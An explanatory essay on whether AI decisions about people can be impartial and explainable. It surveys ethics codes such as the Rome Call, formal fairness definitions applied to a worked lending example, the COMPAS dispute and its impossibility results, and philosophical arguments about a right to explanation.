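# Impartial and explainable AI decisions: can the causes of an output be guaranteed?

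## What is being asked of AI systems that decide about people?

Banks, employers, landlords, hospitals, courts and public offices use artificial intelligence (AI) in decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job interview, which scan a radiologist reads first, and whether a defendant waits for trial at home. Since the late 2010s, governments, companies, churches and professional bodies have drawn up ethical codes for these systems, and most of the codes include two demands. The system should be impartial, which means roughly that personal characteristics that should not count make no difference to the decision. It should also be explainable, so that someone can find out why it gave a particular result and understand the answer.

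### The Rome Call and similar codes

The *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020), from the Vatican's bioethics body, the Pontifical Academy for Life, contains demands for both impartiality and explainability within a few lines of each other. The Academy's president, Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, signed it in Rome on 28 February 2020 together with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government, according to the Rome Call's *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (2022). A few days earlier, the Holy See Press Office (2020) had said that the Call was not an official text of the Academy, so its authority comes from its signatories. Sixteen more signed at a gathering of eleven world religions in Hiroshima in July 2024, and the chipmaker Qualcomm followed in June 2025.

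The Call has six principles: transparency ("in principle, AI systems must be explainable"), inclusion, responsibility, impartiality ("do not create or act according to bias"), reliability, and security and privacy. Its introductory text proposes a "duty of explanation", under which people could learn the logic and purpose of an algorithm that decides about them. For discrimination, it uses the open-ended list in Article 2 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which includes race, sex, religion, political opinion, social origin and property. But a lender can hardly assess a loan without asking what the applicant owns, so someone still has to decide which uses of a listed ground are wrongful.

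Fortune (2020) expected critics to say that the Call, like similar charters, was vague and lacked means of enforcement. The Rome Call's organisers do ask endorsing organisations to make concrete commitments and report on what they have done. The charge of vagueness is harder to answer. "Explainable in principle" could describe a system that a team of engineers might take a year to understand. The summary now on the campaign's website, the Rome Call's *The call*, uses "understandable to all" instead, a much stricter requirement. Neither version defines bias.

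Other codes contain similar requirements. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group, lists seven requirements, which include avoiding unfair bias and explaining systems and their decisions in a way that suits the person receiving the explanation. The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, last revised in 2024) from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, combines fairness and non-discrimination with plain information on the factors and logic that led to an output. All 193 member states of UNESCO, a UN agency, adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) in November 2021. Under it, developers and operators should make "all reasonable efforts" to avoid discriminatory or biased outcomes, and people should have access to the reasons for a decision that affects their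 rights.

The codes differ in how much room they leave for exceptions. The OECD asks for plain information only "where feasible and useful". UNESCO's member states want a degree of explainability that fits the context, and they accept that privacy, safety or security may weigh against it. *Four Conditions for Building Trusted AI Systems*, an article from the engineers' professional association IEEE, uses stricter wording. It states that the basis of a particular decision "should always be discoverable", but it allows less disclosure where little is at stake. All of these are recommendations or pledges, not binding law.

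### Written rules and learned models

An ordinary computer program follows rules that a person wrote. If a bank's credit officers decide that nobody with an unpaid debt gets a loan, a programmer writes that rule into the software. Anyone who wants to know why an applicant was refused can read the rule and ask the officers why they chose it.

Most current AI systems are built differently. Developers collect records of past cases, which for a bank might be several hundred thousand old loans, each marked as repaid or not. They then run a training procedure, which starts from a formula full of arbitrary numbers, computes a result for each old case, compares it with what happened, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the developers stop and keep the current numbers. The finished program is called the *model*. Nobody chose the individual numbers for a reason,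 and a large model has billions of them, so nobody can explain a decision by looking up a condition or asking an officer.

UNESCO's description of AI systems includes the phrase "exploiting data and calculating correlations", and the second half of it matters here. A correlation exists wherever two things tend to occur together, whatever the cause. If borrowers who applied in the morning happened to repay more often in the old records, training may give weight to the hour of application, though the hour makes nobody solvent. (UNESCO also counts older techniques as AI, such as planning and reasoning from stored knowledge, where people write much more of the logic themselves.)

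A *feature* is a piece of information about a case that goes into the model, such as income, age or address. The *output* is what the model produces, which may be a score, a recommendation or a decision. A *protected attribute* is a characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin, that should not affect the decision. Codes differ in which protected attributes they list. For example, UNESCO's list includes age and disability, which the Rome Call's does not name.

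A *proxy* is a feature that carries information about a protected attribute. In a city where ethnic groups live in different quarters, an address reveals a good deal about ethnic origin, as a first name does about sex. A developer who deletes ethnic origin from the records but leaves the addresses in therefore keeps much of the same information. This can happen without any ill will. *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, a comment on the European expert group's work by the campaigning organisation AlgorithmWatch, objected to a definition of bias as prejudice. It gave the example that men and women are not equally likely to cause road accidents. When groups differ in the outcome being predicted, even accurate statistical predictions will differ between them, and people may still dispute whether such predictions are a proper ground for a decision.

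### Transparency, interpretability, explanation, justification

Writers on AI ethics often use these four words interchangeably. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which wrote the European guidelines, used a fifth, "explicability", in its draft of December 2018. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues had introduced that word earlier the same year to cover both intelligibility and explainability. The distinctions matter because an organisation can supply one of these things without the others.

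*Transparency* is the broadest of them. It means access to information about a system, its data and its use. ITI (2022), a trade association of technology companies, describes it as clarity about how a system "is built, operated, and functions". Telling callers that they are speaking to a machine is a form of transparency, and so is publishing source code. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* lists transparency duties in the European Union's AI Act that start on 2 August 2026. These require only that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system or looking at AI-generated content. Such a notice doesn't explain why the system produced a particular output. Full publication may not explain it either, since a person can have every number in a model and still not understand why it produced a single output.

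A model is *interpretable* when it is simple enough for a person to follow its computation directly. Examples include a short list of conditions and a points table that a nurse adds up on paper. IEEE instead applies the word to explanations, and considers an explanation more interpretable when it has fewer rules and those rules have fewer conditions.

An *explanation* is an account of why a model gave a certain output. With an interpretable model, the explanation can be read from the computation itself. With any other model, somebody has to produce it afterwards by a further method, and the result is called a *post-hoc explanation*. Under guidance from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, staff identify the features that significantly influenced the output, put the system's workings into everyday language, and make clear how a statistical result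 applies to the individual concerned. The last step would be easy to skip. If one in five borrowers with records like a loan applicant's failed to repay, that figure alone does not explain a refusal, because another lender might accept the same risk. The explanation also has to include the cut-off that this lender chose.

A post-hoc explanation leaves things out, because a complete one would be as unreadable as the model. IEEE accepts this, calling any explanation "a simplification of the full system", and proposes to measure *fidelity*, the degree to which the explanation and the system agree. It also acknowledges a tension between fidelity and ease of understanding, since a shorter account is easier to grasp but may match the model less well. The principles of the Rome Call, the OECD and UNESCO call for explanations that are understandable, plain or meaningful, but include no test of whether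 they are true. A clear explanation can still be wrong. A *faithful explanation* names what actually produced the output, not just a plausible cause.

A *justification* is an argument that the decision was right. ITI separates it from explainability, which it defines as answering why the system decided as it did, without arguing for the decision. Suppose a hiring model rejects a candidate because of a two-year gap in her CV. "Because of the gap" may be a faithful explanation, but it may not justify the rejection if she spent those years caring for a child. An employer could also tell her that the post needs more experience, which might be a respectable reason for rejecting someone, even if experience played no part in the model's output. IEEE does not separate the two when it writes of a "right to explanation" or "a meaningful justification", but someone who receives a justification instead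 of an explanation learns nothing about what the model did.

### Systems that decide and systems that advise

*Explaining decisions made with AI* (2019), guidance from the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, the ICO, divides AI decisions into fully automated ones and ones with a "human in the loop". In a fully automated decision, the model's output takes effect without anyone looking at the case. When there is a human in the loop, the output goes as advice to a doctor, judge or caseworker, who decides. UNESCO's member states want people to know when AI is used in either kind of decision.

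The same explanation will seldom serve both a person whom a machine has refused and a doctor using a machine's recommendation. The person refused needs to know enough to object. The OECD's text therefore calls for information that lets people challenge an output, and UNESCO's adds that they should be able to put their case to a member of staff with the power to correct the decision. The doctor needs grounds for following the recommendation or setting it aside with a particular patient, usually within minutes.

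Software that is meant only to advise can in practice come close to making the decision. IEEE discusses software that flags tax returns for an official to examine, and thinks it reasonable to keep the method partly secret, since taxpayers who knew it could game it. Its example from criminal courts is more troubling. Forensic laboratories use probabilistic genotyping programs to analyse DNA evidence. The analysts often cannot confirm a program's output by hand, and defence teams who wanted to search the software for faults have not obtained access to it. An expert presents the result in court, but it is hard to say what the expert's own judgement has added.

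Professionals may also misjudge how well they are using a tool. IEEE cites a 2011 exercise by the US standards institute NIST in which teams used software to search for relevant legal documents and estimated what share they had found. One team estimated 81% but had found only 56%. This was one team on one task, but IEEE reports that studies regularly find people unable to judge their own competence with AI tools. UNESCO's text leaves ultimate responsibility with humans in every case, so professionals are answerable for advice they may be unable to check.

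### A lender with three conditions

A hypothetical lender approves applicants who meet at least two of three conditions: a steady income, no arrears (overdue payments on earlier debts), and an address in the northern district of the city. The population consists of group X, 80% of whom live in the north, and group Y, 30% of whom do. Two people apply.

| | Steady income | No arrears | Northern address | Output |
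|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant P | yes | no | no | refused |
| Applicant Q | no | no | no | refused |

The three conditions are the features, approval or refusal is the output, and group membership is the protected attribute. The lender never asks about group membership, but the address is a proxy for it. Real credit models are far larger, but this one is small enough that anyone can check an explanation of P's or Q's refusal against the rule.

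Guidelines differ on whether principles such as impartiality and explainability can conflict. The OECD describes its principles as complementary, while UNESCO says that principles may conflict, and the European expert group wrote in its draft that there is "no set way" to deal with such trade-offs. IEEE wants explanations that do not use unacceptable features such as race or gender. But an explanation that does not mention race does not show that the model ignores race, because the explanation may have left it out.

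That raises a second question about what explanations can prove. Tests on a sample of cases may show that a method of explanation usually agrees with the model. A *guarantee* is stronger because it is a proof that the explanation is correct for every case in a stated range. Applicant P has only one refusal letter, so knowing that the method is usually right is of little help. Another question is whether professionals should base their trust in AI advice on the explanation that comes with it, the system's record of being right, or something else.

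## What makes a decision impartial, and can it be tested?

The philosopher Bernard Gert's definition of impartiality can apply to a person or a program. Under this definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002), someone is impartial in a given respect towards a given group if, and only if, their actions in that respect "are not influenced at all" by which members gain or suffer. Anyone who calls a decision-maker impartial therefore has to specify between whom and in what respect. In the encyclopedia's example, a professor with five children who sits on a hiring committee may be impartial between the candidates but put her own children before other people's at home. A bank's model could likewise be impartial between men and women but not between ethnic groups, or impartial in approving loans but not in setting interest rates.

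This idea of impartiality requires less than the one in the ethical codes. In *Impartiality*, Gert (2005) describes a disgruntled baseball umpire who keeps changing the size of the strike zone, the area in which a pitch counts against the batter, without caring which team benefits. He is a bad umpire because he treats like cases differently, but he is impartial between the teams. The Rome Call's principle of impartiality goes further because it forbids acting on bias. "Bias" is a loaded word, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, because it implies that the consideration in question should be excluded.

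Hooker, in *When Is Impartiality Morally Appropriate?*, objects that many good rules single out who should benefit. A company that rewards its most productive workers pays attention to who gains, but Hooker would still call its managers impartial if they are guided only by productivity and not by how much they like someone. On this account, applying a rule impartially means following only the distinctions that the rule makes relevant. Ordinary software does this well, and the lender's three conditions apply to a friend as they would to anyone else. But people can also apply a rule impartially after choosing it because it favours their own group. With a model, then, most of the dispute is about the rule, and in the lender's case about whether it should include an address.

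The word "influenced" makes Gert's definition a claim about causes. A list of past decisions shows who received what, but not whether group membership affected the result. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) discusses a standard example, a 1970s study of graduate admissions at Berkeley. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones. The gap vanished within departments, because women had applied more often to departments with few places per applicant. Whether the overall gap amounts to discrimination depends on why women chose those departments and whether the university may let that choice affect admission, neither of which can be determined from the admissions figures.

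Courts have a similar problem with judges, whose motives nobody can inspect. The European Court of Human Rights' *Morice v. France* sets out two tests. The subjective test concerns the judge's own convictions and conduct, and the court presumes impartiality until someone proves otherwise. The objective test concerns ascertainable facts, mostly links between the judge and others in the case, that would justify an outsider's doubts. The court relies on the objective test in the vast majority of cases, so it usually decides whether a fear of influence is justified, not whether any influence occurred. Krištofík (2025) compares this treatment of human judges with ways of handling bias in AI systems. Models are easier to test in one respect, because a tester can run the same case thousands of times with only the defendant's name changed, while a judge can't hear the same case afresh.

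### Applying the formal definitions to the lender

Computer scientists have written several versions of impartiality as formulas. For a loan decision, let G be the applicant's group, let D be 1 if the lender approves and 0 if it refuses, and let R be 1 if the applicant would repay. Then P(D = 1 | G = X) is the share of applicants from group X that the lender approves.

To test the lender, suppose that half of each group has a steady income and half has no arrears, and that income, arrears and address are independent within each group. Suppose also that everyone who meets at least one of these financial conditions would repay, and nobody else would. A quarter of each group meets both conditions and gets a loan regardless of address. Half meets exactly one and gets a loan only with a northern address. The remaining quarter gets no loan. Since 80% of group X and 30% of group Y live in the north,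 the lender approves 25% + 50% × 0.8 = 65% of group X, but only 25% + 50% × 0.3 = 40% of group Y.

The simplest definition, *fairness through unawareness*, requires only that the protected attribute is not an input. The lender meets it because its form has no box for group membership, so changing only a person's group cannot alter the output. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) shows that a decision can meet this definition and still be unfair. In its example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one ethnic group also prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that uses car colour but not ethnicity will overcharge that group. In the simplest version of the example, adding ethnicity to the calculation corrects the error.

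Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. For a yes-or-no decision, their condition comes to this, for every two applicants a and b:

|p(a) − p(b)| ≤ d(a, b)

Here p(a) is the probability that a gets the loan, and d(a, b) measures, from 0 to 1, how much a and b differ in ways that matter to lending. The lender refuses applicant P but would approve a northerner with the same finances (a steady income and some arrears), so the left-hand side is 1. If d counts only finances, it is 0 for these two applicants and the lender fails the test. If d treats the district as a real difference in credit risk, the lender may pass. Dwork and colleagues want a regulator or a civil rights organisation to propose the measure and make it public, and they admit that justifying the assumption that such a measure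 is available is among the hardest parts of their framework.

Other definitions compare whole groups. *Demographic parity*, also called statistical parity, requires equal approval rates:

P(D = 1 | G = X) = P(D = 1 | G = Y)

*Error rate balance* requires that people who would behave alike face the same risk of a wrong decision, whichever group they belong to:

P(D = 1 | R = 0, G = X) = P(D = 1 | R = 0, G = Y)

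P(D = 0 | R = 1, G = X) = P(D = 0 | R = 1, G = Y)

*Predictive parity* requires that an approval is equally reliable in both groups:

P(R = 1 | D = 1, G = X) = P(R = 1 | D = 1, G = Y)

*Calibration* extends this to every score the model can return. People with the same score, including those this lender refuses, should be equally likely to repay whatever their group.

| Measure | Group X | Group Y | Equal? |
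|---|---|---|---|
| Share approved | 65% | 40% | no |
| Approved, among those who would not repay | 0% | 0% | yes |
| Refused, among those who would repay | 13% | 47% | no |
| Would repay, among those approved | 100% | 100% | yes |
| Would repay, among those refused | 29% | 58% | no |

The lender therefore has predictive parity but fails demographic parity, error rate balance and calibration. It could truthfully advertise that approved borrowers repay at the same rate in both groups while rejecting nearly half of the good borrowers in group Y. Equal approval rates would not be enough to fix this. Dwork and colleagues warn that a company can reach demographic parity by doing business with the wrong members of a group. This lender could raise its approval rate in group Y to 65% by lending to people who will default.

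### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues proposed a definition that is openly about causes. A decision is *counterfactually fair* to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. For each applicant, with their actual features and group, the definition requires:

P(D with G set to X = 1 | this applicant) = P(D with G set to Y = 1 | this applicant)

Computing this requires a causal model, a set of equations for how each feature arises from other features and from unobserved background factors. The first step is to infer the likely background factors from what is known about the applicant. The second is to change the applicant's group in the model, and the third is to recompute everything that depends on group, including the output.

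Suppose P belongs to group Y, group affects address but not finances, and nothing else affects both group and address. Of every 100 people in the city, 70 would live outside the north if they belonged to Y, and P is one of these. Only 20 of the 100 would live outside the north if they belonged to X. So at least 50 of the 70 would have a northern address if they belonged to X, and P's chance of getting the loan as a member of X is between 50/70, or 71%, and 100%. The address figures cannot narrow that range, but the lender fails at any value in it. The lender would refuse applicant Q, who has no steady income and is in arrears, at any address, so group made no difference to that output.

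Descriptions of this test differ on what stays constant when the group changes. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, holds all other attributes constant. On that reading the lender passes, because P keeps the old address. Kusner and colleagues hold constant only what does not depend causally on group. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) notes more generally that someone must first decide which alternative worlds to consider and how close they are to the actual one.

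Kusner and colleagues also prove that a model is counterfactually fair if it uses only information that group membership does not affect. The lender could pass by dropping the address. But if employers in the city discriminate against group Y, steady income also depends on group and would have to be dropped. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that any counterfactually fair algorithm has equal approval rates, and that a trivial change makes any algorithm with equal approval rates counterfactually fair. If so, much of the causal analysis reduces to comparing approval rates. The first claim assumes that nothing outside the model affects both group membership and the features.

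A less sweeping approach separates the paths by which a person's group can affect an output. At Berkeley, sex could affect admission directly or through the choice of department, and an institution might accept the second path but not the first. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) reports a result by Plečko and Bareinboim that measures based on observation alone can both miss discrimination and raise false alarms. Separating the paths can avoid such mistakes if the causal model is right. But someone still has to decide which paths are acceptable, much as Hooker's rules depend on which distinctions someone has made relevant.

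### The COMPAS dispute

How to define fairness became a public controversy in 2016 because of COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe that rates defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica analysed defendants scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* by Chouldechova (2016) gives the error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated 45% of Black and 23% of white defendants as high-risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black and 48% of white defendants as low-risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

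ProPublica had tested error rate balance. Northpointe replied by testing predictive parity and found that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Other critics of ProPublica showed that the scores were well calibrated. All of these findings were correct. Combined with the reoffending rates in the data, 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, the error rates imply that about 62% of Black defendants with a high-risk rating reoffended, compared with about 59% of white defendants with that rating.

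Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that no adjustment of the tool could have satisfied both. Let p be a group's *base rate*, the share of its members who reoffend. Let TPR (the true positive rate) be the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags as high-risk, and let PPV (the positive predictive value) be the share of flags that are correct. In a group of N people the tool correctly flags TPR × pN. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

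FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The table shows this for two groups of 1,000 people, each with a PPV of 0.8 and a TPR of 0.6.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 300 | 120 |
| Wrong flags | 75 | 30 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
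| False positive rate | 15% | 3.75% |

A person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in the group with the higher base rate. Suppose the developer equalizes the false positive rates by raising the other group's rate to 15%. That group then has 120 wrong flags and 120 correct ones, so only half of its flags are correct, compared with 80% in the first group.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result for tools that output probabilities. They required calibration in each group, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for non-reoffenders in both. These conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate p. If reoffenders average a and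 non-reoffenders average b, then pa + (1 − p)b = p. For fixed a and b, only one value of p solves this equation, unless a = 1 and b = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it comes close to one of the two exceptions. These results don't depend on how the scores are produced, so a panel of human experts would face the same conflict.

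The effect on defendants depends on how a court uses the scores. If a high-risk rating added a year to a sentence, the COMPAS error rates would mean that, among defendants who were not going to reoffend, Black defendants served on average 2.6 months longer than white defendants. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and thinks balanced error rates are preferable in some uses, even if that means giving up some predictive parity.

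The base rates also need scrutiny. Kleinberg and colleagues describe such tools as predicting future arrest, and arrests depend on policing. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, neighbourhoods with more police have more recorded arrests, even though people of different races are equally likely to break the law. A tool could then be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still overstate how much crime one group commits.

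A developer who settles on one group measure may still have to depart from Gert's definition. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) proves for a wide range of such measures that the best compromises between fairness and the decision-maker's aims use different cut-offs for different groups. Two applicants with the same chance of repaying can then get different answers because of their group. In one of the paper's examples, a training method arrived at group-specific cut-offs even without access to the protected attribute.

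### Is the counterfactual question well defined?

Legal scholars and philosophers have also criticized counterfactual tests. In 2020 the US Supreme Court described the test for sex discrimination at work as changing "one thing at a time" to "see if the outcome changes". Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this kind of test rests on a mistaken view of what race is. In her view, discrimination is a concept that both describes and condemns, so detecting it requires an account of what makes up a racial category and a moral theory of what is fair given that category.

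The technical version of the objection is about *modularity*, the assumption that each arrow in a causal diagram stands for a separate mechanism that could be changed without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that this holds for sex or race. They argue that many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what it is to be a woman or a man in a given society. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a job applicant named Jamal who attended Howard University, a historically Black institution. If we change his race to white but keep his name and degree, those details no longer mean the same thing to an employer, and if we change them too, it is unclear what has stayed constant.

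One reply is that experiments do not need to change anyone's race. In a 2004 study, economists sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Some statisticians take such studies to measure the effect of *perceived* race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) question the common practice of equating that effect with discrimination. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, also rejects substituting perceived race for race, partly because we can recognise discrimination by a hiring committee without knowing who perceived what, or when. He argues that the experimenters changed a signal. A name is informative in the experiment because employers can infer something about race from it, and whether it counts as such a signal is partly a social and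 moral question.

Mossé and colleagues defend treating race itself as a cause. A bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson object both because it is crimson and because it is red. These explanations are compatible because they describe one cause at different levels. Race can be related in the same way to the names, places and histories that constitute it. Investigators then have to state which of these they count as part of race, and others can challenge the list. *Which Effect of Race?* (2026) disputes the objection's premise that an effect of race must be a contrast with all else held equal.

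The objection is strongest when a test requires imagining a whole life lived in another group. It is weaker when the test changes a name on a form and runs the model again, because anyone can repeat that physical manipulation. An address is a harder case than a name, and Weinberger sets aside redlining, the practice of refusing credit to whole districts, as more complicated than the cases his analysis covers. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) proposes leaving race as it is and imagining a world without the unjust social processes. For the lender, this would mean asking whether a northern address would still predict repayment in a city without segregation. The paper also considers the difficulty that removing segregation may change almost everything else in that imagined world.

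### Testing a model from the outside

A tester who cannot read the lender's rule can still submit applications and compare the results. If she resubmits P's application with only the address changed, to one in the north, the lender approves it. This proves that the address influenced P's refusal, given P's other answers. Combined with the figures for where the two groups live, it also shows how the rule can work against group Y. It does not show why the lender chose the condition. A manager may have wanted to keep group Y out, or houses in the north may be better security for a loan.

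Testing a rule by changing one entry at a time can also mislead. *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (Cooper and Bousdira, 2026) describes a bonus rule with separate yes-or-no boxes for "male" and "female". A tester who unticks one box and leaves the other blank creates an employee who is neither, and may see the output change even though the rule treats every real employee alike. The opposite error, missing real bias, occurs if only women can take a three-month parental leave. A woman who took it has no male counterpart with the same record, so no valid pair could expose a rule that refuses her because of her sex.

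Showing that something has *no* influence is much harder. The lender's form allows only eight combinations of answers, so a tester can try them all, but a form with thirty yes-or-no questions allows over a billion. If she changes the name on each of 3,000 randomly chosen applications and the output never changes, she can be 95% confident that the name matters in fewer than about one in 1,000 applications of that kind, but she cannot conclude that it never matters.

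Comparing groups requires data that reruns cannot supply. One requirement is each applicant's group, which many lenders, including this one, never ask for. Measuring errors also requires knowing outcomes. P never got the loan, so nobody will find out whether P would have repaid it. The lender's own records therefore cannot show how many good borrowers it turns away in each group.

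## Why would an explanation be owed, and what does the law accept as one?

Outside tests are of limited practical use to someone like applicant P, who would have to guess that the address mattered and then persuade the lender to process a second, false application. The lender could simply tell P whether the address mattered. Philosophers disagree about whether decision-makers owe people such an explanation and what it would have to include. Meanwhile, legislators and courts have created several legal duties to explain decisions.

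### Vredenburgh's argument from self-advocacy

In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a model that rated schoolteachers, and used the ratings to help decide whom to dismiss. The model was complex and proprietary, and the dismissed teachers could not find anyone to explain the result. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) argues that people in this position have a right to an explanation, whether a public office or a company made the decision, and whether or not it used a computer.

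She starts from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of rights as limits on what decision-makers may do at their discretion. On this account, a proposed right has to protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, and do so better than the alternatives would, without imposing a burden that anyone could reasonably reject.

The interest in this case is what Vredenburgh calls *informed self-advocacy*, which means having some say in the rules and being able to adjust one's behaviour to them and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes or unfairness. She thinks this interest is weighty in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid. Secret or very complicated rules threaten it. Her example is Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns the charge and so can neither obey the rule nor appeal.

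People often need an explanation as well as evidence of unfairness, though evidence alone is easier to produce. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, for whom the evidence was enough. In 2012 and 2013 he applied for a series of low-skilled jobs for which he was qualified, and every employer used a personality test and turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest rating, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. But most rejected applicants don't have a father who is a lawyer, and few would see why a feature is objectionable without being told why the employer considers it relevant. For example, an applicant who learns that she was rejected because of her credit score may not know that the employer was using it as a measure of trustworthiness, which it probably isn't.

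Vredenburgh concludes that people are owed two kinds of explanation. One states the rules and the main reasons for them. The other is causal, and describes what generally brings about the outcome the institution cares about, such as repaying a loan, rather than "the causal history of a particular decision". The lender would therefore have to tell P that applicants must meet two of three conditions, why it counts the address, and what tends to help borrowers repay. It would not owe P a record of how the software processed P's form.

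The Australian welfare scheme known as Robodebt shows how knowing a system's general rule can help people contest its decisions. The software checked past benefit payments by dividing a claimant's annual income evenly across the year's fortnights. A fruit picker who earned 26,000 dollars in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including the thirteen in which she had no income and was entitled to benefits. Vredenburgh writes that once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct mistaken debt notices without knowing the details of how the software had handled their own case.

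This worked because the rule was simple. For complex models, Vredenburgh would accept a simpler model that approximates the real one, together with experts who help people for free, as caseworkers help welfare claimants. But she also says that a false explanation is useless or harmful, because people will act on it without success. How rough an approximation she would allow depends on the stakes. Where an institution imposes serious harms or distributes things people are entitled to, she would rule out procedures so opaque that people cannot learn how to comply. She allows more abstract explanations where it distributes benefits.

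Some philosophers reject the right to an explanation altogether. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that the moral reasons for wanting explanations require something that is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to extract from automated systems. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but consider these cases "too rare and scattered" to support a right. How rare they are is an empirical question, and it is hard to answer because mistakes that only an explanation would have revealed are hard to count.

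### Lazar's argument from legitimate power

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, focuses more on everyone who lives under the system than on the person refused.

1. Governments and companies use computational systems to govern, that is, to set, apply and enforce the rules by which an institution works.
2. When some people have power over others, this is in tension with individual liberty, equal standing and collective self-government, even if they use the power well.
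3. High-stakes governing power is therefore acceptable only if those who hold it follow proper procedures (legitimacy) and have a democratic mandate (authority).
4. Neither condition is met unless members of the community can find out that it is met (publicity).
5. They can find out only if those in power can explain how they decide.

The argument depends most on its fourth premise. Lazar supports it by imagining a town that appoints 100 litter constables by a secret random draw and keeps no record of their names. When one of them orders a passer-by to pick up some rubbish, the passer-by cannot tell whether the order is genuine. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constable any authority. A critic could answer that the constable has authority but cannot prove it. The premise is easier to defend for accountability, because voters cannot remove officials for breaking rules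 if they cannot find out that the rules were broken.

Lazar argues that a reasonably competent citizen should be able to find out which rules the system applies, what data went into it, whether it treats like cases alike, and whether a slight change in the data would have reversed the result. The citizen should also be able to learn who made the important choices and by what right. Lazar does not ask for the technical workings of the model. Since the duty to explain is owed mainly to the community, those in power can often meet it by explaining the decision system as a whole, provided they could explain individual decisions if asked.

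The argument may not apply to a small lender with many competitors, since P can go elsewhere. It applies better to a company whose scores most lenders use. Lazar's example is Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, whose chief executive could affect bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling the engineers to prefer one definition of fairness to another.

Lazar thinks the powerful must tell the public how they reached their decisions, as well as give good arguments for them. A wise and kind dictator might be able to justify every decree, but his subjects would still have reason to overthrow him. For Lazar, the difference between explanation and justification matters morally because a justification shows at most that the outcome was right, not that those in power reached it properly.

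Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe a duty of consideration to the people they decide about. The duty covers both what decision-makers believe about a person and how they act on those beliefs, and using an opaque system sometimes violates it. On this view, a lender can wrong P by failing to consider P's case properly, even if P never asks for an explanation and would not have used one.

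### The argument from contesting a decision

A third argument, simpler and the one lawyers use most, is that a right to challenge a decision is worth little without an explanation. A challenge needs a ground, such as an error in the data, a misapplied rule or a factor that should not have counted, and someone who does not know how the decision was made can only guess at one. Explaining a decision for this purpose differs from helping engineers debug a model. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) asks whether the explanations that computer scientists produce are of any use to the people affected.

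An explanation needs to be more than true. Suppose the lender writes to P, "We refused your application because of your arrears." This is correct, because P would have got the loan with no arrears. But P would also have got it with a northern address, and the letter does not mention that, so it does not help someone who suspects discrimination against group Y to make the case. To support a challenge, an explanation has to include the factors that a person might have reason to object to, and the lender has an interest in choosing others.

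### Krishnan's objection

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, doubts that there is a "black box problem" to solve. She argues first that "interpretable" and similar words have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms, so nobody can say whether a given technical method delivers what they want. Second, she argues that people mostly want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as justification or non-discrimination. Insisting on interpretability therefore mistakes one possible solution for the problem, since there may be other ways to achieve those ends.

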